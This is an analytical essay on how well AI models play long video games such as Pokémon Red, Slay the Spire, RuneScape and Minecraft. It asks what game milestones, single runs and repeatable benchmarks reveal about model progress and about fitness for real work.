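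Rocket Hideout and Erika's gym both required the player to pick out small tiles, arrows in the hideout and a tree in the gym. A model could get better at battles, note-keeping and route-finding without getting past either. The furthest milestone a model reaches therefore tends to depend on its weakest ability relevant to the next obstacle, and other improvements only make it faster. Once that ability improves enough, a model can pass several obstacles in one run, as Opus 4.5 did.

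Opus 4.5 also had help from the harness, which Hershey changed before its run to label the sliding arrow tiles as obstructions and to wait until the character stopped moving before taking a screenshot. Both changes made Rocket Hideout easier, although Opus 4.5 still got badly stuck there. Erika's gym is better evidence that the model itself had improved, because neither change affected the tree.

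Chance makes the milestones even harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model has a one-in-1,000 chance each hour of getting past an obstacle and its successor is five times as likely to, at one in 200. If each gets 300 hours, the older model has a 26% chance of getting past and the newer one has a 78% chance. But the chance that the newer model gets past and the older one doesn't is only about 58%. Otherwise, both get past, neither does, or only the older one does.

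Each Claude model had only one or a few long runs, so several successive releases could each improve without reaching a new milestone. Luck can also help a model reach a later milestone. Opus 4.5 appeared to escape the Cinnabar mansion by luck, but it still counts as having reached Victory Road.

For nine months, Claude could not do something that the game required, and Anthropic's other improvements didn't fix it. The plateau was some evidence about whether Claude could work alone on an unfamiliar task with poor visual information, but it was a bad guide to how quickly the models were improving overall.

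### How Opus 4.7 finished the game

Claude Opus 4.7 beat the Champion in May 2026, a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The viewers who had followed Claude most closely thought that small improvements had finally added up to enough to win, and that Opus 4.7 was not a great leap in intelligence over Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

The sequence of runs supports critics of this view. Opus 4.6 had little left to clear besides Victory Road, so once Opus 4.7 could see the floor switches there, it didn't need to be much better at anything else to finish the game. If the same improvement in vision had come two models earlier, it might have saved some time at Erika's gym and attracted much less attention.

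Viewers did notice other changes. In Pokémon, walking into another trainer's line of sight starts a fight. Earlier Claude models never worked this out and treated the fights as more or less random, but Opus 4.7 could dodge trainers it saw on the screen. It also seemed less likely to imagine what it was looking for when it was near its goal. After narrowly losing to the Champion, it bought healing items and used them to revive its fainted Pokémon in later attempts. Opus 4.5 had rarely prepared for needs beyond its current goal.

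Some mistakes were as odd as ever. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past the Pokémon Center because the blue roof made it think the building was a shop. It corrected itself when it found the real shop and compared it with a saved screenshot. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use the card key. It gave up and left, then solved the problem when it came back.

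Opus 4.7's step count can't show how much more efficient it was, because Hershey had let it press more buttons in one step. One viewer suspected that it used more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Longer sequences might have helped Opus 4.6 too, or it might have made more mistakes before it could look at the screen again. Hershey had also removed some earlier aids, including the critic, so not all of the changes to the harness gave the model more help.

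A reader of one account of the run asked whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon, since by then the game was famous enough to be worth doing well at. Another reader replied that Anthropic would presumably have done so earlier, before its rivals won, and that the improvement looked like previous ones. The second reader's view seems likelier, although only Anthropic could confirm it.

### What people expected

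In February 2025, Hershey told The Information that he didn't expect 3.7 Sonnet to finish, and it didn't. He also thought that even if the model got out of Mt. Moon, the Safari Zone would be a serious problem because Claude was bad at finding short routes. 3.7 Sonnet never reached the Safari Zone. Opus 4.5 did, but it had much more trouble in two buildings that, unlike the Safari Zone, have no step limit. Even Hershey, who knew the set-up best, could not tell which obstacles would be hardest for a later model.

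Metaculus, a site that combines people's forecasts of future events, ran questions on when Claude would beat the game. One participant recalls that the 2025 forecasters clearly expected a win too soon. He took some of the blame because others had apparently relied on his regular updates and impressions of Claude's progress. The 2026 forecast was much more accurate. From February onwards, forecasters mostly expected a win in May or June, and Claude won in May.

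The later question was probably easier. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road early in its run, so forecasters could see that one obstacle remained and that Anthropic might fix the problem behind it in its next model. In 2025, they had to guess how many obstacles Claude would hit and how many releases it would need to get past each one. Milestones seem to be a reasonable guide to the near future when the next obstacle is visible and its cause is known, but they gave little warning of the plateau.

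People also came to see the win differently. When The Information asked whether finishing the game would be a sign of human-level general AI, Na Penn laughed and said, "We'd be a lot closer". Hershey said it would make him question some things. Fifteen months later, some of Claude's most devoted viewers were explaining why the win was not a breakthrough. They may have just raised their standards, but they had also seen that Claude won with enormous patience and many errors that no child would make, which nobody could have known in advance.

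Once a model has finished a game, the game is a poorer measure of progress because later models can only improve on speed, so people move on to other games. Claude Fable 5 has played FireRed, a remake of Red. GPT-6 Astra took 24 hours to complete Portal, a first-person puzzle game that takes a person a few hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* (September 2026).

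The bot in that article plays Balatro, a card game loosely based on poker, and has beaten a combination of settings that players widely consider the hardest. Astra makes the strategic decisions and ordinary code does the arithmetic. The bot's builder, Jacopo Attolini, first claimed that it won reliably, then admitted that "reliably might be a strong word". One win shows that a system can win, but measuring how often it wins takes many attempts.

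### Games short enough to play many times

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has built a test that can measure how often a model wins Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player climbs a tower by winning card fights. Between fights, the player picks a route and chooses cards to add to the deck. If the player dies, the run ends and the next one starts from the bottom with different cards and enemies. An experienced person can finish a run in about an hour. Researchers can raise the difficulty level when models start winning.

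Early attempts went badly. In one, around the turn of 2026, Claude died to the boss at the end of the first of the game's three main acts and sometimes confused the rules. On an older benchmark that included the game, Gemini 2.5 did best of the models tested and got about halfway.

In Epoch's SpireClimb test, a model has to click the right things on the screen and play long stretches without help, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*. They report that within six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of their runs at the base difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, also reports a best result of 20% at the hardest difficulty. Top human players win an estimated 85% of their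 runs there.

These percentages are much more informative than a single finished game. A rate of 98%, for instance, requires at least 40 runs, and the difference between 98% and almost nothing isn't luck. Small differences take many more runs to confirm. If Sol's true win rate were 20% and Astra's were 17%, it would take roughly 1,300 runs of each model to distinguish that gap clearly from chance. These scores don't show that Sol is the better player at the hardest setting.

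The best models have almost no room left to improve at the base difficulty, but they lose at least four runs in five at the hardest level. Someone who saw only the base score might think the game was solved. Pokémon Red has only one difficulty, so once a model can finish it, there's no harder version to show what the model still can't do.

Slay the Spire is nearly a decade old, and models have trained on a lot of writing about it, so Epoch also tested them on Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest difficulty, more than in the original. But the sequel's hardest difficulty is easier than the original's, and top human players win about 95% of their runs on it. Mantell and Stewart take the sequel's results as a sign that models aren't winning from prior knowledge alone.

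The sequel's results have also changed quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* (July 2026) reported that leading models had not won any games in an assessment of five set-ups. It also cited the developers' figure that human players win 16% of the time at the lowest difficulty. Three months later, Astra was winning more than twice that often at the highest difficulty. The two tests used different models and software, so not all of the improvement comes from the models. The 16% also includes beginners, and Astra is still far behind experts.

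The Decoder's article was mainly about an agent that stores tactical rules for recurring situations. It won six games out of ten with the stored rules and three out of ten without them. With so few games, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big more than a third of the time. Repeatable games are informative only if researchers run them enough times.

*RuneBench* tests models on RuneScape, an online role-playing game in which players earn experience points and raise skills such as mining, cooking and woodcutting by practising them. The models write short programs that read the state of the game and control a character on a private server, rather than looking at the screen. They can also search a folder of guides from the game's wiki.

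Harbor's *maxbittker/runebench*, the version that other people can download and run, has 15- and 30-minute tasks for individual skills. The benchmark first measured the total experience a model gained, which discouraged exploration because the best strategy was often to repeat one simple activity without stopping. The score is now the highest rate of experience gained in any 15-second window. A model can spend most of the task reading guides, collecting equipment and travelling to a better place to train, and still get a high score if it ends up with a very fast method.

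This rewards a kind of planning, because the model has to give up experience now to earn it faster later. But it rewards hardly any persistence, since in principle a model could score well and then do nothing useful for the rest of the task. It also measures how quickly a model responds. The developer tried shorter tasks and found that they penalised models that read a lot first and models that produced text slowly.

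The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows benchmark results, reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken first place from GPT-5.5. Sol's combined peak rate was 7,400 experience points a minute, compared with 6,370 for GPT-5.5. This 16% gain fits the view that game milestones track progress between model generations. However, the benchmark's developer warns that the scores are noisy because the game is complex and each model has played only a few times. The order of the two models is plausible, but the size of the gap between them is still uncertain.

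## The view that games are a poor guide to real work

People who worry about the stalls and people who count milestones both assume that playing a long game is enough like working for performance in the game to be evidence about performance at work. Some observers doubt this, and the best known is probably Julian Togelius, the New York University researcher who said of the Pokémon streams that a model's first problem is working out what the pixels mean. In a 2026 paper, he and his colleagues argue that a program that beats a famous game has usually shown little beyond its ability at that game. According to *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary from his own engineering school, NYU Tandon, they think language models that do well at familiar games often rely on elaborate custom software and play much worse without it.

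Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper as forecasting "almost certain failure" for a language model facing a game it has never seen. Togelius proposes a much harder test than finishing Pokémon. A system would have to win the top 100 games on the online game shop Steam or on Apple's App Store, without having trained on them and in roughly the time a person needs. *AI GameStore* (2026) ran a similar test on 100 games modelled on those shops' best-sellers. The best models scored under 10% of the human average on most of them.

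That result dates from February 2026, and "almost certain failure" is now too strong. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation, which writes tests of general reasoning, released a set of small, unfamiliar games that people can solve completely. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model at launch scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). These games are far smaller than commercial games, so Astra hasn't passed Togelius's test, but models can evidently now learn some games they haven't seen before.

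Togelius wants a large and changing collection of games at the centre of AI testing, and objects to drawing conclusions about general ability from a single game. He also thinks failures are more informative than wins. In his view, a system that can't handle a new video game, which is a simplified and controlled world, is unlikely to cope with the real one. He is therefore sceptical of the milestones and partly agrees with the people who worry about the stalls.

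### How a game differs from a job

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, explains that researchers like games because the rules limit their scope, which makes them easier to study than the full complexity of reality. Predicting how a model will do at work therefore requires asking what the rules leave out. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Togelius says that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games". He was talking about a Google agent that plays 3D games and might one day help control robots, but the remark fits office work too.

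A player of Pokémon Red knows the goal from the start, and the goal never changes. Workers often have to find out what their client really wants, choose between two urgent requests, or decide when a report is good enough. Finishing the game doesn't show that a model can do any of this, so in this respect its score overstates its ability. Popular Science draws a similar contrast between chess and *Red Dead Redemption*, an open-world western in which it's hard to say what winning would mean. People who take the stalls as a warning can answer that a fixed goal makes them more worrying. Claude always had the goal of finishing the game, and it still spent weeks searching the wrong floors of an office building. It also had to set its own smaller goals, and it made many of its mistakes in doing so.

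The set of possible actions is small too. A Game Boy has eight buttons, and it is hard to ruin a game permanently by pressing them, whereas someone with a work email account and a company credit card can do many kinds of harm. In IBM's *Classic text games are the new frontier for AI benchmarking*, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech says that ordinary video games allow a player hundreds of actions, while games that take typed commands allow "quadrillions" of phrases. This again suggests that Pokémon makes the model look more capable than it would be at real work. But a small set of actions also rules out workarounds. Claude needed the card key to get through Silph Co., while a worker without a key could call the caretaker or hold the meeting somewhere else. A model can often avoid a task it is terrible at when doing real work, but in Pokémon it has to keep trying until it succeeds, so in this respect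 the game understates what the model could get done.

The game also responds within seconds. A worker may wait months to learn whether a proposal was any good, which is another reason to think that games are easier. The advantage depends on the model using the response, though, and it doesn't always. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) builds on earlier measurements by Gumaan of how small models behave after a failed action, when the failure and the error message are both in their context. Gumaan defined the "corrective gain" as the drop in the log-probability that the model will repeat the failed action:

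*G* = log *p*(repeat, without the record) − log *p*(repeat, with the record)

A useful error message should make *G* positive. If the model had a 10% chance of making the bad move before it saw the record and a 20% chance afterwards, *G* would be about −0.69, and the message would have done harm. Gumaan found a negative *G* for every model tested that had been trained to follow instructions, mostly because the text of the failed action was in front of the model to copy. Those tests covered software tools and program repair, so the problem isn't confined to games. The models were much smaller than the ones on the streams, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's repeated attempts to pass a barrier it had recorded as impassable look similar.

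The game's quick responses also give a player little help in judging larger decisions. When Claude walked into a wall, the next screenshot showed that it hadn't moved, but nothing showed that it was on the wrong floor. It could go for weeks without any sign of whether its plan was sound, as a person might at work. The game therefore gives less feedback than the sceptics suggest.

Working alone mostly makes models look worse than they are. One programmer said that Opus 4.5 writes many notes and plans in text files, he reads them and makes small corrections, and the model carries on. Nobody corrected Claude's notes on the Pokémon stream, where a single false sentence could set it back by days. But colleagues change their minds, forget what they agreed to and want incompatible things. The characters in Pokémon do none of this and repeat the same line as often as the player asks, so a model would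 probably do worse in a job that consists largely of dealing with people than its play suggests.

Pokémon has no deadline, and researchers often remove the time pressure from games that have it. Hu et al. (2026), in *Lmgame-Bench*, tested 13 models on games including Super Mario and, according to their *Lmgame Bench* slides, paused the game until the model replied. Hackaday's *Claude Plays DOOM* (2026) describes a version of the 1990s shooting game that advances a few frames at a time while Claude decides where to move and when to fire. A model that does well under these conditions might do badly at tasks that need fast reactions. Time limits can also affect judgement. A developer who worked on a benchmark of command-line tasks noticed that agents behaved less rationally when given a deadline.

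Few desk jobs need reactions within a second, so pausing the game while a model thinks seems fair in a test of desk work. Togelius calls real-time play from the screen alone "hard mode", and a model that fails at it could still be a good accountant. The total time a model takes matters more. An employer might accept GPT-5.1's pace on Pokémon Crystal, which was about three times as long as a person needs, but not the weeks Opus 4.5 spent in one building.

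Finally, mistakes in Pokémon have minor consequences, and some critics think a patient enough player could finish it without playing well. Pokémon clearly overstates ability in this way, but other games are less forgiving. In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, a character's death is permanent. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won it in September 2026, on its third attempt. Most employers would not accept two failures before a success. Hideaki Fujiwara (2026), writing for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, describes a study in which the newest models struggled late in Slay the Spire at its hardest setting because they played too safely. When mistakes are serious, models seem to show a different weakness from the ones viewers saw in Pokémon. Some work is forgiving too, such as programming, where people keep every earlier version of their code and can go back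 to it.

These differences bias game scores in both directions, and nobody has measured how large any of them is. A game score probably overstates how well a model would do an open-ended job alone and understates how well it would do well-defined tasks alongside people. That makes it a poor basis for estimating what share of a job a model could do.

People who use milestones can reply that they only compare models on the same game, where colleagues and deadlines are missing for all of them. This reply supports comparing how well models play the game, but it doesn't show that an improvement at Pokémon comes with an equal improvement at work.

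The size of the gap between play and work was easiest to see with Opus 4.5.

### Opus 4.5 as a programmer and as a player

Someone who knew Opus 4.5 only from its game stream in the winter of 2025–26 would have badly underestimated its value to a software company. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) dates a turning point to November 2025, when Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made coding agents "reliable daily drivers" for software engineers. The programmer who corrected Opus 4.5's notes thought it could write a thousand lines of good code in a day with some human feedback, and he was alarmed by how capable it had become. Around the same time, the model spent four days in the game circling Erika's gym and trying to cut through the roof.

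Togelius's explanation, in Smith's *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*, is that coding is a "well-behaved game" with clear rules, a definite goal, and immediate feedback from debugging and testing. Companies have also trained their models on enormous amounts of code but far fewer records of people playing games move by move.

Suppose a model edits the code of a billing system to fix a fault, and a test then fails. The test report names the function and gives the expected and actual results. If the model misunderstood how the function works, the report shows the mistake within a minute. At Erika's gym, Claude believed there was a way through the wall, and nothing contradicted that belief. The character stayed where it was, which also happens when a player is one tile away from the right spot. The same tendency to trust a bad guess could therefore do far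 more harm in Pokémon than in programming.

NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* notes that a language model can write a playable game from a single request but can't play one well. Togelius said of language models, "They absolutely suck. All of them," after adapting an older game-playing benchmark to test them.

A model may also fail at a game because it misreads the screen. Long Phan of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, told IBM that tests such as Pokémon are "vision-loaded", which makes it hard to separate seeing from reasoning. He and his colleagues built *TextQuests* (2025) from 25 text adventures of the 1980s, some of which take a person more than 30 hours. They call it "an effective proxy" for tasks in which an agent must stay focused and keep track of what has changed.

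Opus 4.5 also did poorly in a game without pictures. *Playing With AI* describes an experiment at the University of Twente in which several chatbots each played the text adventure Zork five times under each set of instructions. ZDNet Korea reports that Opus 4.5 did best, with about 75 of the 350 points. In one run, it dropped its lantern to mark the way through a maze and later had no light in a dark area. GPT-5.2 kept reopening a mailbox that it had already emptied. Neither a detailed guide to the game nor the models' extended-thinking settings made a significant difference. Five runs is a small sample, and a chatbot has less help than the agents that programmers use, but poor vision can't explain these mistakes because the game is all text.

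People who take the stalls as a warning can accept all of this and say that programming is the exception. Code is text, and tests catch many of the errors in it. No test can show within a minute whether someone handled a negotiation with a landlord well or was right to close a shop. If quick checks made Opus 4.5 dependable at programming, it should have been less dependable in jobs without them, and the stream would have been a fair warning about those jobs. Togelius's paper supports this view, since it describes models as limited outside well-structured domains.

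But accepting this reply means abandoning the broader claim that a model which gets stuck in a children's game can't be trusted with any long work. Plenty of valuable work is done in text, and some of it has built-in checks, such as the rule that an accountant's books must balance. The reply also makes programming sound easier to check than it is, because a model can pass its tests and still have built the wrong thing.

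### Single runs, changing conditions and fame

Even someone who thinks games resemble work could object to how the evidence was collected. Most models have had only one full run at Pokémon, which is weak evidence of how often they would succeed. A model that wins one run in 20 on average has a 5% chance of winning its first. At 95% confidence, a single win therefore rules out only success rates below about 5%, and a single failure rules out only rates above about 95%.

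A few more runs don't give a much more precise estimate of a model's success rate. Astra lost NetHack twice and then won. If the three attempts were comparable, the result fits a true success rate of anything from about 1% to more than 80%. Kenny also wrote that Astra came close to winning on its first attempt. If it had won then, people would have said that Astra beats NetHack on its first try, though the model would have been the same.

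Conditions also change between runs. Hershey more than once changed Claude's software along with the model, and when both change at once, a single run is unlikely to show which change mattered. Viewers who followed the stream closely concede that Pokémon isn't a rigorous benchmark.

People who track milestones can reasonably answer part of this objection by pointing out that a long run includes dozens of separate obstacles, so it is more than one trial. If a new model crosses Mt. Moon, finds the ship and clears the arrow maze much faster than the old one, luck probably doesn't explain all three. But the obstacles aren't fully independent, because a model carries the same notes and team from one to the next. A lucky accident early on, such as Opus 4.7 throwing away Dig, can also help it for the rest of the game.

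Fame also distorts the evidence. Pokémon could draw a thousand viewers late on a Friday night, while experiments with other games attracted much less interest. People hear about first wins and funny failures, but seldom about an ordinary run of an obscure game. If 20 hobbyists each set a model to play a difficult game, and each run has a 5% chance of winning, there is a 64% chance that at least one wins, and that run is the most likely to get written up. The Claude stream suffers less from this problem than most, since its failures were public.

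Researchers can answer the objection about single runs better with shorter games that they can repeat, such as Slay the Spire, than with any argument about Pokémon. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same prompts and found that their games separated stronger models from weaker ones. But a run of an hour can't show what happens to a model's notes after three weeks, which was the main attraction of Pokémon.

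### Tests that companies advertise

Once a company advertises a result, its rivals and the people working on the next model have a reason to try to beat it. They can train on similar material, adjust the software around the model, or publish only the best of several runs. Each can raise the score without an equal improvement in anything else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes worse once people aim at it.

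Specialised game-playing programs show how narrow skill at a game can be. NYU Tandon's summary of the Togelius paper describes programs that learned a game through millions of attempts, then failed when the colours or positions of objects on the screen changed. A general model wouldn't fail this way, because its developers train it on far more than one game. The worry is that its score on a famous game will overstate its other abilities.

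Pokémon has been open to this pressure since Anthropic's chart of February 2025, and more so since Google's report on Gemini's win. The Claude runs give little sign that it had an effect, since Anthropic's models took so long to finish. ARC-AGI-3 is a better example. OpenAI (2026) claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the test. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, but it uses the 62.7% from its standard software to compare the model with others.

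Practising on a game isn't necessarily cheating, however. Hu and colleagues trained a model on Tetris and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and it improved at a range of other tasks. If that holds for larger models, a company that trains on games to win a contest may also produce a more capable model. The game score would still probably overstate the gain, since the model practised the game and not the other tasks.

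Researchers can also test models on games that nobody could have prepared for. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which Togelius co-wrote, uses a system that can keep producing new games and levels. People who use milestones to judge models would point to Astra's wins at Slay the Spire 2 within months of the game's release.

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) argues that new games are not enough to test for general intelligence. Its title refers to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks that people can put odds on and uncertainty that they can't. The paper concludes that the programs that won earlier contests involving many different games had adapted to a family of similar environments and couldn't adapt to anything outside it. It proposes games whose rules change without warning. Pokémon Red, whose rules have been the same since 1996, doesn't test whether a model can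 handle that kind of change, which employees face when their company changes its software, prices and manager in the same month.

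## Whether finishing a long game takes planning or only patience

Players of Pokémon Red also keep every badge they earn, so someone who has beaten Misty never has to beat her again, however badly they play afterward. During the debate over Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, a commenter on LessWrong argued that this makes finishing the game poor evidence of planning. The commenter reasoned that because overall progress can't be reversed and each obstacle is a fairly self-contained fight or maze, a player with a decent chance of blundering through each one will "fail upwards" to the end.

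According to this argument, the game breaks the long task into short ones, and the player only has to solve them in turn. An agent working alone on a month-long project would have to divide the work for itself, and finishing Pokémon wouldn't show whether it could.

### Why a bad player can be sure to finish

Suppose a game has 20 obstacles, and in any hour the player has a 5% chance of getting past the one in front of it. An obstacle with a chance *p* per hour takes 1/*p* hours on average, so the whole game takes

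*T* = 1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + … + 1/*p*₂₀ = 20 × 20 = 400 hours.

How long the player takes depends on luck, and about nine runs in ten would take between 270 and 550 hours. But it is certain to finish eventually, and the chance that it is still playing after 1,000 hours is less than one in a million.

A much better worker who gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, but can't go back and repair a mistake, finishes the job correctly with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the weak game player had only one try at each obstacle, with a 5% chance of clearing it, it would get through all 20 about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

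Most real work lies in between, because people can fix many of their mistakes. If the worker repairs half of them, the chance of success rises to 60%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to 90%. But it has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, and Pokémon makes many mistakes obvious. If Claude wrongly wrote down that it had crossed Mt. Moon, it still couldn't walk into the next city. By contrast, a wrong figure in a report doesn't stop the report from going to the client.

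### What patience did for Claude

Opus 4.5's run fits the argument for patience well. Viewers repeatedly declared the run doomed and called for Hershey to step in, but Claude eventually found the way through by chance. The viewer who wrote up the end of the run concluded that "persistence does wonders", and thought that a person with Claude's weaknesses would have given up long before. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* compares Claude finding the key in the Cinnabar mansion to monkeys finally typing Shakespeare. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* credits the model with "inhuman patience" and suggests that it can't remember enough of its experiences to get bored.

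The distribution of Opus 4.5's steps also fits the patience explanation. If one of the 20 obstacles in the invented game has a 0.1% chance of being cleared each hour instead of 5%, that obstacle alone takes 1,000 hours on average, while the other 19 together take 380. A patient player should therefore spend most of its run in a few very long stalls, as Opus 4.5 did.

However, the argument holds only if every obstacle has some chance of giving way for as long as the player keeps trying. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to talk to Bill, another thousand hours wouldn't have helped as long as it only repeated the same circuit of buildings. Opus 4.5 sometimes narrowed its search in the same way. One viewer complained that it could spend days looking for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without walking more than 20 tiles in that direction.

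Opus 4.6 spent months in Victory Road without getting out. Once trying every tile stopped working, it began to doubt that there was a switch at all. Its chance of escaping in any given hour probably fell over time, because a player that no longer expects to find a switch looks for one less carefully.

#### Could random button presses finish the game?

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* quotes a friend who claimed that somebody had already finished Pokémon by pressing buttons at random. The writer later corrected this, because the completed attempts had involved some human direction. Commenters thought a truly random player would need a "galactic" amount of time.

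If a puzzle requires 20 particular presses in a row on a Game Boy's eight buttons, a random player would need about 8²⁰ presses to find the sequence. At ten presses a second, that would take more than three billion years. Real puzzles allow some variation, but even a 5% chance of solving one each hour takes a lot of competence, because the model has to read the screen, win most fights and walk roughly where it means to go.

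The writer still thought Claude would have done better if it had explored more at random and relied less on careful but short-sighted reasoning. This seems plausible for Mt. Moon, where Claude's false belief about Route 4 led it to leave the cave on purpose whenever it made progress.

Players can also lose progress or throw away things they need. One commenter described a fight with Lorelei, the first of the Elite Four, that can go on practically forever. The player's Pokémon gets locked into a move that never runs out, and Lorelei's Pokémon keeps healing before the move can knock it out. The commenter put the chance of escape at about one in 68 quindecillion. None of Claude's long stalls came from a trap like this, so it matters less than losing progress inside a dungeon, as Claude did in Mt. Moon. Good notes make such losses easier to recover from. Opus 4.7's notes on the boulder puzzles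 let it solve them again several times, even when it didn't need to.

### Going back for Strength

The gold teeth that Opus 4.5 left in the Safari Zone are a harder case for the argument that patience is enough. Boulders block Victory Road, with no instructions nearby. The player has to recognise that it needs the move Strength, remember that the park's warden trades Strength for the teeth, go back to another city, pay to enter the park, find the teeth before running out of steps, and take them to the warden. It must then teach the move to a suitable Pokémon and return. The game does not break this part of the task into short pieces, and a model that only tried things in Victory Road would never get through, because it has to get Strength elsewhere.

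Opus 4.5's quick return for the teeth was planning in the sense of working backwards from a goal to what the goal requires.

Claude hadn't planned ahead, though, and leaving the teeth behind the first time only led to a detour. To finish Pokémon, a player seems to need to work out what it is missing once it is stuck, but rarely to prepare beforehand. In many jobs, people who work this way face worse setbacks, such as waiting six weeks for a permit they should have requested in the spring.

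### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a run of Minecraft, a game that protects the player's progress less. Players gather materials, craft tools and fight monsters in a large, randomly generated world made of blocks. The game has no fixed story, but players usually count killing a boss called the Ender Dragon as finishing it. According to Scientific American, the AI researcher Jeff Clune had named the dragon as an even bigger target for AI than finding a diamond. Dreamer, a program that learned the game by playing it, took about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, a task that takes an expert 20 to 30 minutes.

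In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of Google's newest model into one world, each with its own character. A single paragraph of instructions about the game told the agents to defeat the dragon by any means survival mode allows and to divide the work as they liked. The agents never saw the screen. They wrote short JavaScript programs, such as one to walk to a place and mine the iron there, ran them through the open-source library Mineflayer, and read the text that came back. The median program ran for about half a minute.

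The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The researchers could have stopped the run at any point but never intervened.

Players can lose progress in Minecraft in ways they can't in Pokémon. A character that dies drops everything it is carrying, and the items soon disappear. One agent burned to death with twelve portions of blaze powder, an ingredient the team needed to find the dragon, and a monster's fireball destroyed another pile of items. Getting the powder home took more than six hours. But the characters had unlimited lives, and their chests, portals and shelters stayed where they were. Each character died about once every 11 minutes on average, so a team with one life each would soon have been out of the game.

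#### What the agents planned

The paper divides the run into thirteen steps that depend on one another, from bare hands to the dragon. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour and another answered with a different plan, but they quickly settled into roles, with one collecting food and another going down for diamonds. They got through the early steps fast and within two hours had iron tools, diamonds and a working portal to the Nether, a second world where some of the ingredients are.

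They also needed pearls from creatures called Endermen, which are dangerous in the open. An Enderman attacks a player who looks at it, but it can't fit under a ceiling two blocks high, so three of the agents built low shelters and let the Endermen come to them. The team had collected 15 pearls by the middle of the sixth hour.

The clearest planning came in the eleventh hour of play. The way to the dragon's world is in an underground building called a stronghold, and players can throw a special item that flies toward the nearest one. A single throw gives only a direction. An agent called janesick threw two from different places, recorded each flight every 50 milliseconds, and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres away and 43 metres from the right room. A patient player without a plan would have kept throwing the item and walking a bit until it got there.

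The agents had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, as Faldor and colleagues acknowledge, so they may have already known these tricks. But they gathered the ingredients in the right order themselves.

#### What they repeated

The team reached the dragon's world after 13 hours and 17 minutes and took nearly 14 more hours, over half the run, to win the fight. The dragon killed them 69 times. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing it to full health. The agents could read the dragon's health and the number of its current behaviour phase directly from the game, and any guide to the fight explains the crystals, but they took about eight hours to identify the problem and find a way to reach them. They then stacked dirt beside each pillar, climbed up and broke the crystals one by one in under five hours. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal broke.

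These eight hours look a lot like Claude's stalls. The agents kept attacking a dragon they couldn't beat until one of them asked why it never got weaker. They did vary what they tried, and they wrote down rules, such as never waiting on the platform where they arrived. Once, all four jumped to their deaths within six minutes so that the empty world would unload and a stuck dragon would reset. Claude also blacked out deliberately in Mt. Moon, but its blackouts undid its progress, while the agents' deaths fixed a problem.

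The agents also caught some false beliefs faster than Claude did. One second after burning to death, an agent reported that it was back with the blaze powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Each agent had its own context, so a mistake in one didn't automatically spread to the others. The critic in Gemini's Pokémon harness read the same context as the player, which made it much harder for the critic to catch the player's mistakes.

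Faldor and colleagues write that winning required a coherent plan across thousands of dependent steps. That seems too generous, because the plan had only thirteen dependent steps. The thousands were programs, of which 22% ended in an error and many others retried something that had already failed. Still, winning meant keeping thirteen steps in order for more than a day, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do.

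The conditions were also fairly easy. On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Mineflayer reported exactly which blocks and creatures were nearby, including those behind solid rock, and a plugin planned the characters' routes. The paper describes one run, the first the researchers launched, so we can't tell from it how often the team would win.

#### Earlier runs by hobbyists

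Two community projects had already reported killing the dragon. Malde's used a planner and a separate model that selected actions, and it ran on Peaceful, the easiest difficulty, in a world chosen for speed-running. A group called AI Bengineering used a single Claude Opus 5 agent on Normal difficulty, with 37 ready-made tools. That agent took 3 hours and 56 minutes, made 388 tool calls, died once and cost about $93, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. The Gemini team's win cost about $520. DeepMind bases its claim to the first autonomous completion on its agents having had no human-written, game-specific tools beyond the standard library.

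The comparison suggests that much of the repetition in the Gemini run came from getting basic actions to work. A single agent with good tools died once, on a harder setting, while four agents that had to build their own tools died 605 times. The models also differ, and each result is one run, so these results don't show that Claude is the better planner.

### Counting the cost of finishing

A patient player and a planner can both finish a forward-only game, but the time they take distinguishes them. In the invented game with 20 obstacles, a player with a 50% chance per hour of passing each one finishes in 40 hours on average, and the player with a 5% chance finishes in 400.

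Every model in the table below finished its game.

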